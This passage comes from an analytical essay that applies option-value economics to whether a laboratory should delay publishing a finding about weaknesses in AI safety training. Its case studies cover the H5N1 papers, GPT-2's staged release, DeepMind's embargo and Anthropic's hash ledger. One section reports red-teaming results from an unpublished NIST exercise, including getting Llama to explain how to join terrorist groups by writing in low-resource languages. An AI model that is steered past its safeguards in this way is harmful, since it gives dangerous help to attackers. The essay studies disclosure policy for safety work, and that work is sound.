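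*Investment under Uncertainty* (List and Haigh, 2010) tested whether people decide this way. In one of its contracts, a buyer pays 10 units, receives 3 at once, and later receives either 12 or 1, depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a cage. Someone who waits sees the ball before deciding but gives up the 3. Buying at once is worth −0.5 on average and waiting is worth 1. If the high payoff were 20 instead of 12, both values would rise by 4 and waiting would still be better. If the low payoff were 5 instead of 1, buying at once would be worth 1.5 and waiting would still be worth 1, so buying at once would be better.

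The experimenters gave contracts of this kind to students and to professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. For two contracts on which the standard investment rule and the option rule lead to different choices, only about a fifth of the students bought at once. Changing the high payoff did not significantly change the students' choices. Because a simple dislike of losses would produce much the same pattern, the experimenters also recruited traders, who tend to show less of it. The traders also paid attention to the low payoff and ignored the high one. However, the participants knew the odds and were playing for a few cents per unit. The experiment is evidence that people can follow the option rule when they are given the figures, but a laboratory deciding whether to publish has to estimate them itself.

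### Why the result does not need risk aversion

The calculation so far has treated a loss of 10 as being as bad as a gain of 10 is good. A laboratory that weighs gains and losses this way is risk-neutral, so it would accept a certain 2 in exchange for the gamble of publishing now. It should still wait, because waiting is worth 6.4. Waiting lets the laboratory decide not to publish if it learns that the outcome would be bad, which is valuable even to a laboratory that doesn't mind risk.

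Risk aversion would strengthen the case for waiting. Publishing now leads to either 10 or −30, while waiting leads to either 8 or 0. A cautious team would accept a lower expected value to rule out the −30. Only a strongly risk-seeking team would publish now for the chance of getting 10 instead of 8.

Bernanke's results do not depend on attitudes to risk either. In his model, more severe or more probable bad outcomes make an investor more inclined to wait, even if good outcomes also improve enough to raise the average. Suppose the search procedure mattered more in both directions, so that it was worth 20 if benign and −50 if dangerous, and delay still reduced the benefit by 2. The net present value of publishing immediately would rise from 2 to 6. But the advantage of waiting over publishing immediately would grow from 4.4 to 8.4, because the expected harm avoided would rise from 6.0 to 10.0.

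### Guesses and unlimited harms

The figure of 6.4 is close to the best that waiting could achieve. It assumes that testing settles the question for certain, that the laboratory can learn the answer without publishing anything, and that nobody else makes the finding public in the meantime. It also assumes that the laboratory publishes everything or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions about the quasi-option value change when the choice is not all or nothing. A laboratory that could release the method without the code would also need to calculate the value of that choice.

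Estimating the inputs is a more serious difficulty. A firm planning a widget factory can look up what widgets have sold for, but the laboratory has no comparable record for a new kind of finding. It would have to guess the probability of danger and the size of the harm, and small differences in those guesses can reverse the answer. In the table, waiting is better if the finding has a 10% chance of being dangerous and worse if the chance is 5%. Few teams could reliably tell those probabilities apart. If two teams agreed on 5% but one put the harm at 60 instead of 30, the team with the higher estimate should wait, because waiting would avoid an expected harm of 3.0 and lose only 1.9. The other team should publish.

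Sometimes the answer stays the same even when the estimates are far off. In the base case, waiting is still better if either the true chance of danger or the true harm is half what the team thought. Publishing now is slightly better only if both are half as large, since waiting would then avoid 1.5 and lose 1.8. A team can run this kind of check in minutes. The bad news principle makes it easier, because the team needs to estimate only the loss from delay, the chance of danger and the size of the harm, not the full benefit of publishing.

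Such checks do not help if the harm has no upper limit. Suppose someone on the team believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that the finding will contribute to a catastrophe, and rates the catastrophe's harm at 100 million on the same scale. The expected harm is then 100, more than all the other figures in the example combined. If the team sets no limit on how bad the catastrophe could be, any chance above zero is enough to rule out publication, regardless of the finding's benefit or the length of the delay.

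Testing could end such a delay only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe to exactly zero. Otherwise, the same calculation would still rule out publication afterwards, and the quasi-option value would be zero.

The same reasoning can apply to withholding. A procedure that finds weak spots in safety training might, with some tiny probability, help researchers prevent the catastrophe the team fears. Withholding it would then have unlimited expected harm too, and subtracting one unlimited figure from another gives no answer. The team would have to assign the catastrophe a finite harm, however large, and ask whether publication is more likely to cause or prevent it. When the stakes are that high, the decision depends almost entirely on those probabilities, which the two-period model cannot be used to estimate.

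## What can be learned by waiting

The value of waiting came to 6.4 on the assumption that a test would show for certain whether the search procedure is dangerous. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and some questions have no test. Whether waiting brings information (premise 3) and whether that information could change the decision (premise 4) therefore depend on what the laboratory needs to know and how it could find out.

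For most findings, a delay might settle four questions:

| Question | Source of evidence | Does it require publishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers use the finding? | Testers who have only an attacker's access try to use it | No |
| How severe would the harm be? | Experiments on how much the finding helps with a harmful task | No for the harm of each use, yes for the number of uses |
| Do defences work? | Developers repair a model and attack it again | No, but developers need the finding in confidence |
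| Who else has it? | Private enquiries, and other groups' papers | No, but private enquiries often fail |

The laboratory could test whether attackers can use the search procedure by giving testers an ordinary chat window and several months to try. One success would prove that attackers could adapt the procedure. Failure would be weaker evidence that they couldn't, since a real attacker might have more skill, time or luck.

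The laboratory could also measure how much help someone using the adapted procedure could get from a model with a task such as planning a fraud. But private tests could not establish how many people would use the procedure for fraud, because that depends on what criminals want and what other tools they have.

It is hard to learn who else has made the same finding because laboratories keep unpublished work private. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, says that before announcing the model the company did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. Even after the announcement, it was largely unable to learn how far attempts to replicate the model had got. Publishing might prompt other groups to disclose their work, but it would also show them where to look, and so change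 who has the finding.

### Waiting for better defences

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Testing for bias produces information, while preparation and adaptation make later publication safer.

In the running example, suppose the laboratory learns nothing during the delay, but developers improve their filters, so that publishing a dangerous finding late is worth −10 instead of −30. Publishing late is then worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10, or 4.4. This is more than the 2 from publishing now, so the laboratory should wait even though premise 3 fails completely.

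Better defences also make learning less valuable. With the old filters, learning whether the finding is dangerous raises the value of waiting from 0.4 to 6.4. With the new filters, it raises the value from 4.4 to 6.4, because a mistaken publication does less harm. A team that adds the full 6.0 from learning to the gain from better defences counts some of the avoided harm twice.

The two reasons for delay also call for different work. A laboratory waiting for information needs a good test, while one waiting for defences needs somebody to build them. Developers can't repair weaknesses they don't know about, so the laboratory may have to share the finding privately, as Microsoft did in its protein-screening project. If it tells nobody and runs no tests, it will probably gain little information and few defences by waiting.

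### How good the test has to be

Suppose the laboratory can run a test that flags 80% of dangerous findings and, by mistake, 10% of benign ones. The laboratory will publish a finding if the test does not flag it. These rates are invented, like the payoffs in the example.

The probability that the finding is benign and passes the test is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the test raises an alarm, the laboratory publishes nothing and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.72 × 8 − 0.04 × 30, or 4.56.

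With a weaker test that catches 50% of dangerous findings and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, waiting is worth 0.64 × 8 − 0.10 × 30 = 2.12, barely more than the 2 from publishing now.

| Test | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 6.40 |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 10% | 5% | 67% | 4.56 |
| Catches 50%, false alarms 20% | 14% | 38% | 2.12 |
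| No information | no test | no test | 0.40 |

If c is the share of dangerous findings the test catches and f is the share of benign findings that set off a false alarm, the value of waiting is:

0.4 + 6c − 6.4f

The formula holds as long as the laboratory publishes after a pass and withholds after an alarm. Catching ten percentage points more of the dangerous findings adds 0.6, and raising the false alarm rate by ten points subtracts 0.64. False alarms matter about as much as missed dangers here because, although a single missed danger is much worse than a single false alarm, benign findings are four times as likely as dangerous ones.

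Tests also cost money and staff time. Fisher and Hanemann point out that information is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value. For the laboratory, that value is the difference in expected payoff between waiting for the result and publishing now. It should spend at most 2.56 on the better test and 0.12 on the weaker one, in the same units as the other payoffs, and staff time alone might use up the 0.12.

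The team will not know its test's error rates exactly. It could estimate them by running the test on older attack methods whose dangers are already known, although a new procedure may behave differently. With a 10% false alarm rate, the test must catch more than about 37% of dangerous findings for waiting to be better than publishing now. If the team believes the test catches 80% of them and it really catches 50%, waiting is still worth 2.76.

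Even an informative test can fail premise 4. After waiting, the laboratory should publish if the chance of danger is below 8/38, or about 21%. Suppose the team starts with a 5% chance of danger and uses the weaker test. An alarm raises the chance to only about 12%, so the team should publish whatever the result, and the delay only loses benefit. The better test could change the decision, because an alarm would raise the chance of danger to about 30%. But waiting for it would be worth 6.54, less than the 8 from publishing now.

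In the base case, the starting chance of 20% is just below the 21% threshold, so almost any alarm changes the decision. This example is therefore unusually favourable to learning. If a team is already fairly sure either way, a delay is worthwhile only if it can produce much stronger evidence.

### Learning that requires release

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about a piece of land arrives over time whether or not anyone develops it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. They include research that somebody has to plan and pay for, as long as it does not depend on the development. Biologists, for example, can study whether local plants have medicinal uses without anyone building on the land. In dependent learning, the information comes only from the development. An oil company off the California coast, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether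 there is enough oil to sell.

Independent learning is what a laboratory can find out about a finding's effects without publishing it, for example by testing the search procedure through a chat window. Dependent learning requires publishing all or part of the finding. Learning how many criminals would use the procedure is dependent, because they have to hear of it first.

If the effects of a finding can be learned only by releasing it, a laboratory that withholds everything learns nothing about them, which is a reason to release something. Freeman made this point and other economists reached it separately. Fisher and Hanemann accept it and say that it needs no algebra. How much to release is a harder question. Freeman assumed that any development, however little, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the answer depends on how much information each further amount of development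 brings.

Suppose private tests cannot show whether the search procedure is dangerous, but partial publication can. The laboratory might publish a version that works on only a few kinds of model and watch what attackers do. Suppose this version brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. If the finding is benign, the laboratory gets 1 at once and 7.2 from publishing the rest late, a total of 8.2. If it is dangerous, the laboratory loses 3 and publishes nothing more. Partial publication is then worth 0.8 × 8.2 − 0.2 × 3, or 5.96. Publishing everything now is worth 2, and waiting without learning anything is worth 0.4.

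Partial publication is less advantageous if the limited version causes a large share of the harm, which is likely when the main danger lies in the idea. If the limited version brought a tenth of the benefit but caused half the harm, partial publication would be worth 3.56. If it caused all the harm, partial publication would be worth only 0.56, and the laboratory would do better to publish everything at once.

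Before relying on this argument, a team should check that it can get the evidence only by releasing the finding. Fisher and Hanemann treat this as a factual question and believe that independent learning is often more relevant, especially when the uncertainty is about damage. A team eager to publish can easily claim that only publication will reveal what happens, even when testers under a confidentiality agreement could discover most of it.

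*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the same kind of choice for a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost. More uncertainty about future technology makes both piloting and waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying at once. Partial publication resembles the pilot because it is a small step taken partly to learn. But a firm that abandons its pilot loses only what it spent, whereas a laboratory can't take back what it has released. The comparison therefore fits private sharing with a few trusted testers better than it fits public release.

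### When expecting to learn favours publishing

Even independent learning does not always favour caution. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein studied a wider class of two-step decisions than Arrow and Fisher had, and derived a condition that determines whether the prospect of learning makes the first decision more or less cautious.

De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains the idea through the value of information after the first decision. Let a be the size of the first act, such as the share of a finding that the laboratory publishes now. Then:

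Δ(a) = (value of choosing a if information will arrive) − (value of choosing a if it won't)

A decision-maker who expects to learn more maximises the same thing as one who does not, plus Δ(a), the value of the information after a first step of size a. If a bigger first step would leave the decision-maker less able to use what they learn, Δ(a) falls as a rises, and expecting to learn favours a smaller first step. If a bigger first step would make the information more useful, expecting to learn favours the bigger step.

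In the running example, perfect information is worth 6.0 to a laboratory that has withheld the finding and 0 to one that has published it, because the latter has nothing left to decide. The condition for caution holds in this example, but less clearly once developers can repair harm or a delay can make the laboratory miss its chance.

Suppose again that a standards body will choose its tests this spring, and that the finding has no value if it comes out later. This time, developers can run an emergency repair programme that costs 6 and cuts the harm of a dangerous finding from 30 to 5. The chance that the finding is benign is 0.7. If no information is coming, publishing without the programme is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. Publishing with it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 6, or −0.5, because developers have to pay for the programme even when the finding is benign. Both values are negative,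 so the laboratory should withhold the finding.

Suppose that tests already under way will show after the spring whether the finding is dangerous. If the laboratory has published, developers will run the programme only if they need it, so publishing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 11, or 3.7. If the laboratory has withheld the finding, the results will come too late to be useful. Publishing is therefore the better choice when the laboratory expects these results, although withholding was better without them.

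Epstein's condition concerns the shape of the difference between two payoff functions, and De Lara notes that it is difficult to connect to the basic assumptions of an economic model. A laboratory can still ask, without the mathematics, what it could do about a bad test result if it had already published and what it could do if it had waited.

### The influenza papers of 2011–12

The US government's handling of two bird flu papers is a case where delay brought new information. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each mutated the H5N1 virus into forms that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model human infection. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both manuscripts in autumn 2011. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the experiments answered an important question, since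 nobody had been sure that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. But the board feared that the details would let others build such a virus.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that two papers on H5N1 avian flu report their general conclusions but omit methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The National Institutes of Health issued a statement on the board's review on 20 December 2011. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that the board was unanimous.

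In February 2012 Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data to a World Health Organization meeting, clarified some points and then revised their manuscripts. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it had the revised papers, new epidemiological information that was not public, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

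The majority's reasons, as NSABB recorded them, closely match the questions a delay might settle. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets, so the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence about how the virus was evolving in the field also suggested that knowing about specific mutations might improve surveillance. Kawaoka, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, thought that a better understanding of this public health benefit had influenced the board.

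All of this was independent learning. The authors, public health officials and security experts supplied the information in restricted meetings while the methods stayed unpublished. The second recommendation came just over three months after the first was announced.

The six dissenters looked at the same material and concluded that Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They thought his modified viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain. They also doubted that surveillance systems could use the mutation data soon. Most members had changed their minds after getting more information, but they and the dissenters still disagreed about the danger.

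It is also unclear how much of the change came from learning. The board knew more by then, but it was also judging revised papers. Officials had also ruled out redaction, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, so members had to vote for full publication or none. Someone who still preferred redaction might have voted for full publication as the lesser evil.

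One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers gave a "one-sided" picture of the risks and benefits. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* reported his complaint; it was published by CIDRAP, a research centre that Osterholm directed. NIH rejected the charge in May, and its official Amy Patterson replied that he had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Whoever was right, a laboratory also risks a one-sided review when the people who want to publish choose the tests and the people who give evidence.

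### GPT-2, released in stages

In the influenza case, the evidence came while the methods stayed unpublished, but OpenAI's partial publication of GPT-2 in 2019 itself produced evidence. Models far more capable than GPT-2 are now free to download, but OpenAI left an unusually detailed account of what it learned. GPT-2 was a trained model, not a finding, but a company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once they are published, just as it can't recall a paper.

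OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It had four versions, which differed in their number of parameters, a rough measure of size, and it released them over nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models |
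| August | 774 million | The first version of OpenAI's report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI planned to study each model's risks and use the results to decide about releasing the next one. It also made agreements with four universities and research institutes to study detection, bias and misuse. Solaiman and colleagues report findings from two of the four.

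Researchers working with Cornell University tested how believable the models' news stories were. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models, and 200 people per model each rated one story. On a credibility scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of model size. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. By the date of this result, October 2019, OpenAI had already published the second-largest model, with 774 million parameters, but still had to decide whether to release the largest, which seemed to add little to the danger of false news. However, every story continued the first sentence of the same newspaper article, so the study covered only a narrow part of what the models could write.

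Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and the resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. In a small sample, the extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's new detector identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but the company warned that detection researchers often assumed attackers had limited means.

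OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found a few explicit plans to misuse GPT-2 and some discussion of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May. It found no direct misuse in those forums, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues add that governments and other skilled groups are much harder to observe.

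Silence on public forums is therefore imperfect evidence that a release is safe. In the running example, suppose that half of dangerous releases would lead to visible misuse within six months and that benign ones never would. Six quiet months would then lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 11%. That is useful but far from reassuring, and it is even weaker evidence about a larger model if the danger begins only above a certain size.

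Some of this learning did not require a public release. Participants in Cornell's study read stories without using the model, and Middlebury's researchers could have worked with a copy supplied in confidence. Monitoring real misuse and seeing what the public would build did require release. By November, developers had used GPT-2 for code completion, writing aids and games, which OpenAI counted as evidence that larger models would also be beneficial.

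Many critics thought OpenAI had nothing to wait for. Crootof reports that some accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others said it had betrayed its mission and should call itself "ClosedAI". Researchers who had built a similar system called GROVER argued that releasing large models helps defenders, because a model that generates fake news is also good at detecting it. OpenAI accepted that release had some benefit but replied that it also enables misuse. Its own best detector used a different kind of model, which partly contradicted GROVER's results.

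While OpenAI waited to learn more, other people tried to copy GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, set out to reproduce the largest model and planned to publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and Crootof says he did so to help establish norms for responsible release. His copy was weaker than the small model OpenAI had already released, so withholding it probably prevented little harm. A group at Brown University did publish a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it was possible.

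OpenAI conceded in its report that keeping the largest model secret was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate it from what was already public. The company said that its findings gave it confidence, but it is hard to tell how much the final release depended on these findings, since holding the model back was also achieving less each month. No stage produced evidence that stopped or reversed the plan, so the case cannot show whether bad news would have done so.

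Who collects the evidence also affects how much others should trust it. OpenAI's partners had to show the company their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and get its written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't seem to risk losing access if they report unflattering results.

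Staged release also needs enough time between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

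## What waiting costs: lost safety work, credibility and leaks

Even an informative test may not be worth the wait. Premise 5 requires the information to be worth more than what is lost by waiting, and the running example has so far counted only the drop in a benign finding's value from 10 to 8 when it is published one period late. The true loss could be much larger. Withholding can also damage the laboratory's credibility, and the finding may leak before the tests are finished.

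### How much delay the example can bear

Let d be the share of the benefit that delay destroys, so that a benign finding published late is worth 10 × (1 − d). In the base case, d is 20%. Publishing now is worth 2, and the table shows how large d can get before waiting is worth less. As before, the payoffs and error rates are illustrative, and the calculations do not come from a published source.

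| Test | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if delay destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 × (1 − d) | 75% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms 10% | 7.2 × (1 − d) − 1.2 | 56% |
| Catches 50%, false alarms 20% | 6.4 × (1 − d) − 3 | 22% |

A laboratory with a perfect test should wait even if delay halves the benefit. With the weak test, increasing the loss from 20% to 23% reverses the decision, and no team could estimate the loss that precisely.

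A deadline can raise the loss above even the 75% limit. If the paper came out after the standards body had chosen its tests, the delay might destroy 90% of the benefit, and no test would be good enough to justify waiting.

### Whether publication helps defenders or attackers

How much safety work is lost to a delay depends on what defenders would have done with the finding. One way to think about this, from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, is to ask whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse.

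Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It therefore most helps attackers of middling ability, who can use the research but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing working code widens it.

Defenders must meet the same two conditions, but protection also requires that someone work on a solution, that an effective one exist, and that it reach the people who need it at an acceptable cost.

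Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so secrecy protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this makes a reasonable case for disclosure once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

In some other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

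Shevlane and Dafoe think that the weaknesses AI research exposes are often hard to fix, more like flaws in physical locks than flaws in software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. They describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud worked because people identify each other by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up.

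Automatic detection of AI-generated content is only a partial remedy. Attackers can train their systems to avoid a detector. In tests of the fake news model GROVER, articles that had already passed its detector were harder for it to catch, unless it was trained on many of them. Detecting a cloned voice might also require monitoring telephone calls, which would be very expensive and produce many false alarms.

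Defenders in AI are sometimes large technology companies with strong research teams. These companies may be the most likely to reach the same insight on their own, in which case publication adds less to their defences. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

This conclusion comes from comparing fields, not from tracking what happened after particular papers appeared. It also covers only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the wider benefits of open science, so a paper could help attackers slightly more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

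By their own criteria, the laboratory's search procedure looks more like a software flaw than a cloned voice. It exposes weaknesses that a company hosting its own model can repair for every user at once. Delay is therefore harmful, because defenders could have started repairs immediately. If people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot force them to install a repaired version, so publication helps attackers more.

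How much a delay harms safety work also depends on which defenders would use the paper. A large developer might find the procedure on its own within a few months and lose little by waiting, while a university group might never find it and would have to work without it for the whole delay.

The laboratory can reduce this loss by sharing the procedure privately with developers while it runs its tests. Suppose sharing halves the loss, from 20% of the benefit to 10%. Waiting for the weak test is then worth 2.76 instead of 2.12, which is clearly better than the 2 from publishing now. But more people would then know the procedure, and any of them could leak it.

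### A delay with no safety purpose

In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacked AI systems from four companies to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised the event with a US government partner. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) does not name the partner, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies it as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

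The organisers chose the attackers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online exercise, which had 457 participants. The teams were to look for weaknesses and judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for this kind of testing. Their targets included Meta's language model Llama and a program from Synthesia that generates video avatars.

The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. They could get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by writing to it in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

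NIST did not publish the resulting report. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms this and hints at a political reason by noting that the date was January 2025, the month the US presidency changed hands. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

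These accounts are mostly anonymous and differ on what the officials feared. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. None of the reported reasons involves attackers. Nobody is reported to have been testing how dangerous the 139 methods were, or waiting for companies to finish their repairs.

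Because no one expected to learn anything during this delay, its quasi-option value was zero. Withholding the report may have kept some methods from attackers, but NIST could have achieved that by publishing it without the most dangerous details. The four companies could at least start on repairs, since their representatives attended the exercise, but other developers did not get the warning. A firm building a product on Llama, for example, would have wanted to know that a question in Gujarati could get past its safeguards.

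The loss was also unnecessary by the government's own standards. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which gives lessons from another contest, held with the security company Gray Swan and other partners. Kennedy and colleagues publicly described the Arlington exercise a year after it took place, but their short paper sets out its design and does not list the methods.

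### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When a laboratory withholds a finding for safety, outsiders have to take its word that the finding exists and is dangerous. OpenAI's critics refused to do so over GPT-2, and Anthropic met similar doubts in 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, but withheld the details of more than 99% of them because nobody had patched them yet.

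Although these were flaws in ordinary software rather than findings about AI systems, outsiders had the same difficulty checking them. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the model's 244-page system card, which describes its tests and risks, did not give the number of flaws, their severity or the rate of false positives. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

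Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of such delays, because companies also keep research secret to make money. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, and its sources said the purpose was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Some papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

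Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the unfavorable comparisons would embarrass Google without helping attackers. Research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models might help attackers, but it would also warn OpenAI's customers.

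In these reports the scientists describe the embargo as commercial, so it is not an example of a company using safety as a pretext. But it shows why outsiders would find a pretext hard to recognise. Anyone who could not read the paper could not tell whether a company had held it for six months to protect its sales or to test its dangers. A company could also have both reasons for holding a paper, since a method for training models more cheaply is valuable to competitors for the same reason that it carries an acceleration hazard.

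DeepMind has also lost trust by publishing safety information late. In 2025 British lawmakers complained that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before issuing a six-page summary of the model's tests. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes their letter, which called the delay a failure to honour a commitment and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". A DeepMind spokesperson defended the company to Fortune. Withholding safety information about a product people are already using is harder to excuse than holding back a paper before anyone has used its method.

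The laboratory in the example can subtract lost credibility from the value of waiting as a fixed amount, as it would the price of a test. Waiting is worthwhile only if the loss is below the same limits: 4.4 with a perfect test, 2.56 with the better imperfect test and 0.12 with the weak one. Nobody can measure a reputation on this scale, but almost any loss of trust would exceed 0.12.

Some of the damage falls on other people. If developers come to think that laboratories exaggerate dangers for publicity, they may ignore the next warning, even from a laboratory that has never exaggerated.

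### Keeping trust while withholding

A laboratory can begin by stating what it is withholding and why. Most usefully, it can state the question it expects to answer and the date by which it will decide again whether to publish. For example, outsiders can check a statement such as "We are testing whether attackers can use this method through a chat window, and will decide by June." A flat six-month embargo has no stated question and would last just as long if the researchers learned everything in the first week, so it gives outsiders nothing to check.

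But such a statement reveals the claim, which may be the most dangerous part of the finding. The laboratory could describe the subject more vaguely, as "a result about safety training", but outsiders would then have less to judge.

#### Outside review

Reviewers who can read the withheld material can vouch for it without making it public. In 2025 OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on safeguards against biological misuse of its models. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with the protections removed, and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. Outsiders still had to trust someone else's assessment, but they could rely on the institute, which does not profit from the models.

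A review helps the laboratory's credibility only if people know it took place. British lawmakers complained that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. A review also helps less if the laboratory can choose a friendly reviewer or suppress an unfavourable verdict.

#### Publishing a hash

A laboratory can also prove later that it had a document today, without showing it to anyone now. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the string or construct another file that produces the same string.

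A laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of a document now, which is a short string computed from its contents, and release the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash from the document and compare the two. A match shows that the laboratory had that exact document when it published the hash and did not rewrite it after learning how things turned out. This also protects the laboratory's claim to have been first.

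Carlini and colleagues used this method for flaws they could not yet describe. They published hashes of their reports and promised to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) had grown to 7,349 hashes. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge developers had patched 629.

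A hash shows that a document existed, but not that its contents are true. A dishonest laboratory could write two reports with opposite conclusions about whether a method works, publish both hashes, and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and is marked as withdrawn. Outsiders can count the entries that never led to a published report.

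Anthropic dates each entry from its own records, and explains that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore rely on the day the hash first appeared in public. If a document is short, an attacker could guess its wording, hash the guesses and look for a match. A laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

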